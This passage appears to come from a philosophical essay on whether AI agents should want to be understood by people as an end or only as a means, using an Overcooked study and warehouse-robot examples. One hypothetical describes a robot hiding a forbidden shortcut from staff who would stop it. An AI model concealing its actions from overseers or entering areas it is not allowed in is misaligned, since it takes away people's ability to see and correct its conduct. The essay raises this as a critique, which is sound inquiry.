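People can sometimes make up for a machine's opacity without changing the machine. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a version of *Overcooked* in which a separate program predicts the AI cook's next few moves and shows them to the human player as a trail of arrows. The cook becomes more predictable to its partner without having to change how it acts. The arrows show only where the cook is going, so the player still has to work out why.

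### A means or an aim

Artificial agents that work with people can benefit from being intelligible to them. Companies also have reason to sell systems that their customers can work with, and developers try to follow a model's written reasoning to find out why it behaves as it does. But an agent that makes itself intelligible only to get results has no reason to do so when it would get the same results without being intelligible.

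Suppose the robots in a warehouse can flash a light before each turn, which takes one second. If a robot turns near a person without flashing, both have to stop, and the robot loses ten seconds. Over 100 turns, flashing every time takes 100 seconds. If people are nearby for 30 of those turns, flashing prevents 300 seconds of delay, so the robot saves time overall. If the company replaces most of its staff and people are nearby for only five turns, flashing prevents only 50 seconds of delay, and a robot designed only to minimize lost time will stop doing it.

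A robot that could detect people might flash its turn signal only when somebody was there, which seems harmless. It is more worrying when being understood hinders the robot. Suppose it can save 20 seconds by cutting through an area where it isn't supposed to go, but staff who saw what it was doing would stop it and delay it by a minute. It used to signal its turns to save time, and now it has the same reason to hide the shortcut.

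Velleman's human agents can have reasons for secrecy too, but they want to be understood for its own sake, and secrecy normally frustrates that aim. If an artificial agent had a similar aim, it would have a reason to avoid a shortcut that was hard to understand, even when nobody was likely to notice, though it might still take the shortcut.

People mostly live among other people, so wanting to be understood by those around them means wanting to be understood by people. An artificial agent could have the same general aim and satisfy it entirely among machines, or perhaps alone, as a community of one. Being an agent would not by itself give it the narrower aim of being intelligible to people, so its makers would have to give it that aim or rely on its training to produce it.

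Even the narrower aim would not make the agent kind. Hugo's neighbours understand him well, and an artificial landlord that evicted every tenant who was a day late with the rent would be easier to understand than one that made exceptions.
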